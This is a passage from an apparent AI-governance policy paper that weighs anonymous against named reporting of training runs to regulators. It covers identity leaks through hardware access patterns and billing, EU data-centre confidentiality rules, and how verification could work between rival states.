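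Training reports are rarer, but they can follow recognisable patterns too. A may always use the same chips, round its figures the same way or file on the last day of the month. Secure hardware doesn't hide every pattern. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that chips can encrypt the data in memory while observers still see when and where a program reads it. A facility that processes confidential reports could reveal that a training record is long by taking longer to process it.

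Billing can also reveal A's identity. If A's account receives a refund of exactly 199,873 credits and the registry publishes a payment that leaves the same amount, the two are easy to match. All reporters should use the same software, send messages of one standard size after a random delay, and receive refunds in round amounts. These measures add little overhead for a few thousand reports a year, but they can't hide a building or the large purchases of compute recorded in P's invoices and A's accounts.

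### Whether anonymity towards the regulator is worth having

Confidential named reporting is simpler, and governments already use it for similar data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires larger data centres to report their energy use and other figures every year. The European Commission and national governments see each site's figures and must keep them confidential, while the public sees only national and EU totals. The regulation also allows some anonymity within a named report, since an operator that rents space to customers with their own servers may collect those customers' figures through an anonymous internal system.

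Other laws protect secrets in much the same way. California exempts developers' risk and incident reports from public records requests, and restricts reports on internal use to staff who need them. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year. Article 53 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends confidentiality duties to trade secrets in model documentation. Courts can still order disclosure. In a 2024 competition case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing trade secrets was suitable, necessary and appropriate, according to Oxford Law Blogs.

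Confidentiality doesn't guarantee good reports. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that only 36% of eligible data centres had reported under the EU's rules, and that the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. When reports are named, officials can at least find out who is missing and which figures to question. With anonymous reports, they would need separate proof that every registered developer had filed.

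The same case also shows why a developer might not want to rely on a legal promise. Schmidt and Joyner report that Microsoft and an industry group proposed the confidentiality clause, and that legal scholars think it may break the EU's transparency obligations. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap it, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). Their reasons concern the environment, and there is a good case for publishing that data. But a government that holds named reports can change the rules on who sees them after companies have filed, a risk that doesn't arise if it never receives the names.

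Gloria Z argues that a treaty restricting dangerous AI needs verification because states have strong incentives to cheat, but warns that strict enforcement could turn into mass surveillance. A register of training runs could later help a government tax a company, favour its competitor or choose targets for espionage. Rival states may not have a regulator they would all trust with such a register, even with legal limits on its use.

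Within one country, these dangers seem too small to justify anonymity towards the regulator. The regulator can often guess who trained a very large model anyway, and without names it loses its best means of correcting and punishing false reports. Strict access rules and publishing figures only in aggregate protect developers from most rivals, with much smaller drawbacks.

Between rival states, each national regulator could instead keep the names of its own developers and send the treaty body only totals, chip-hour tags and commitments. The treaty body could look for duplicates, draw random samples and ask the national regulator to question a developer. Joint unmasking would be the last resort. A state could still shield its own companies, so foreign inspectors would need access to meters and sites. If a country has only one developer capable of a 10^26 FLOP run, naming the country identifies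 the developer.
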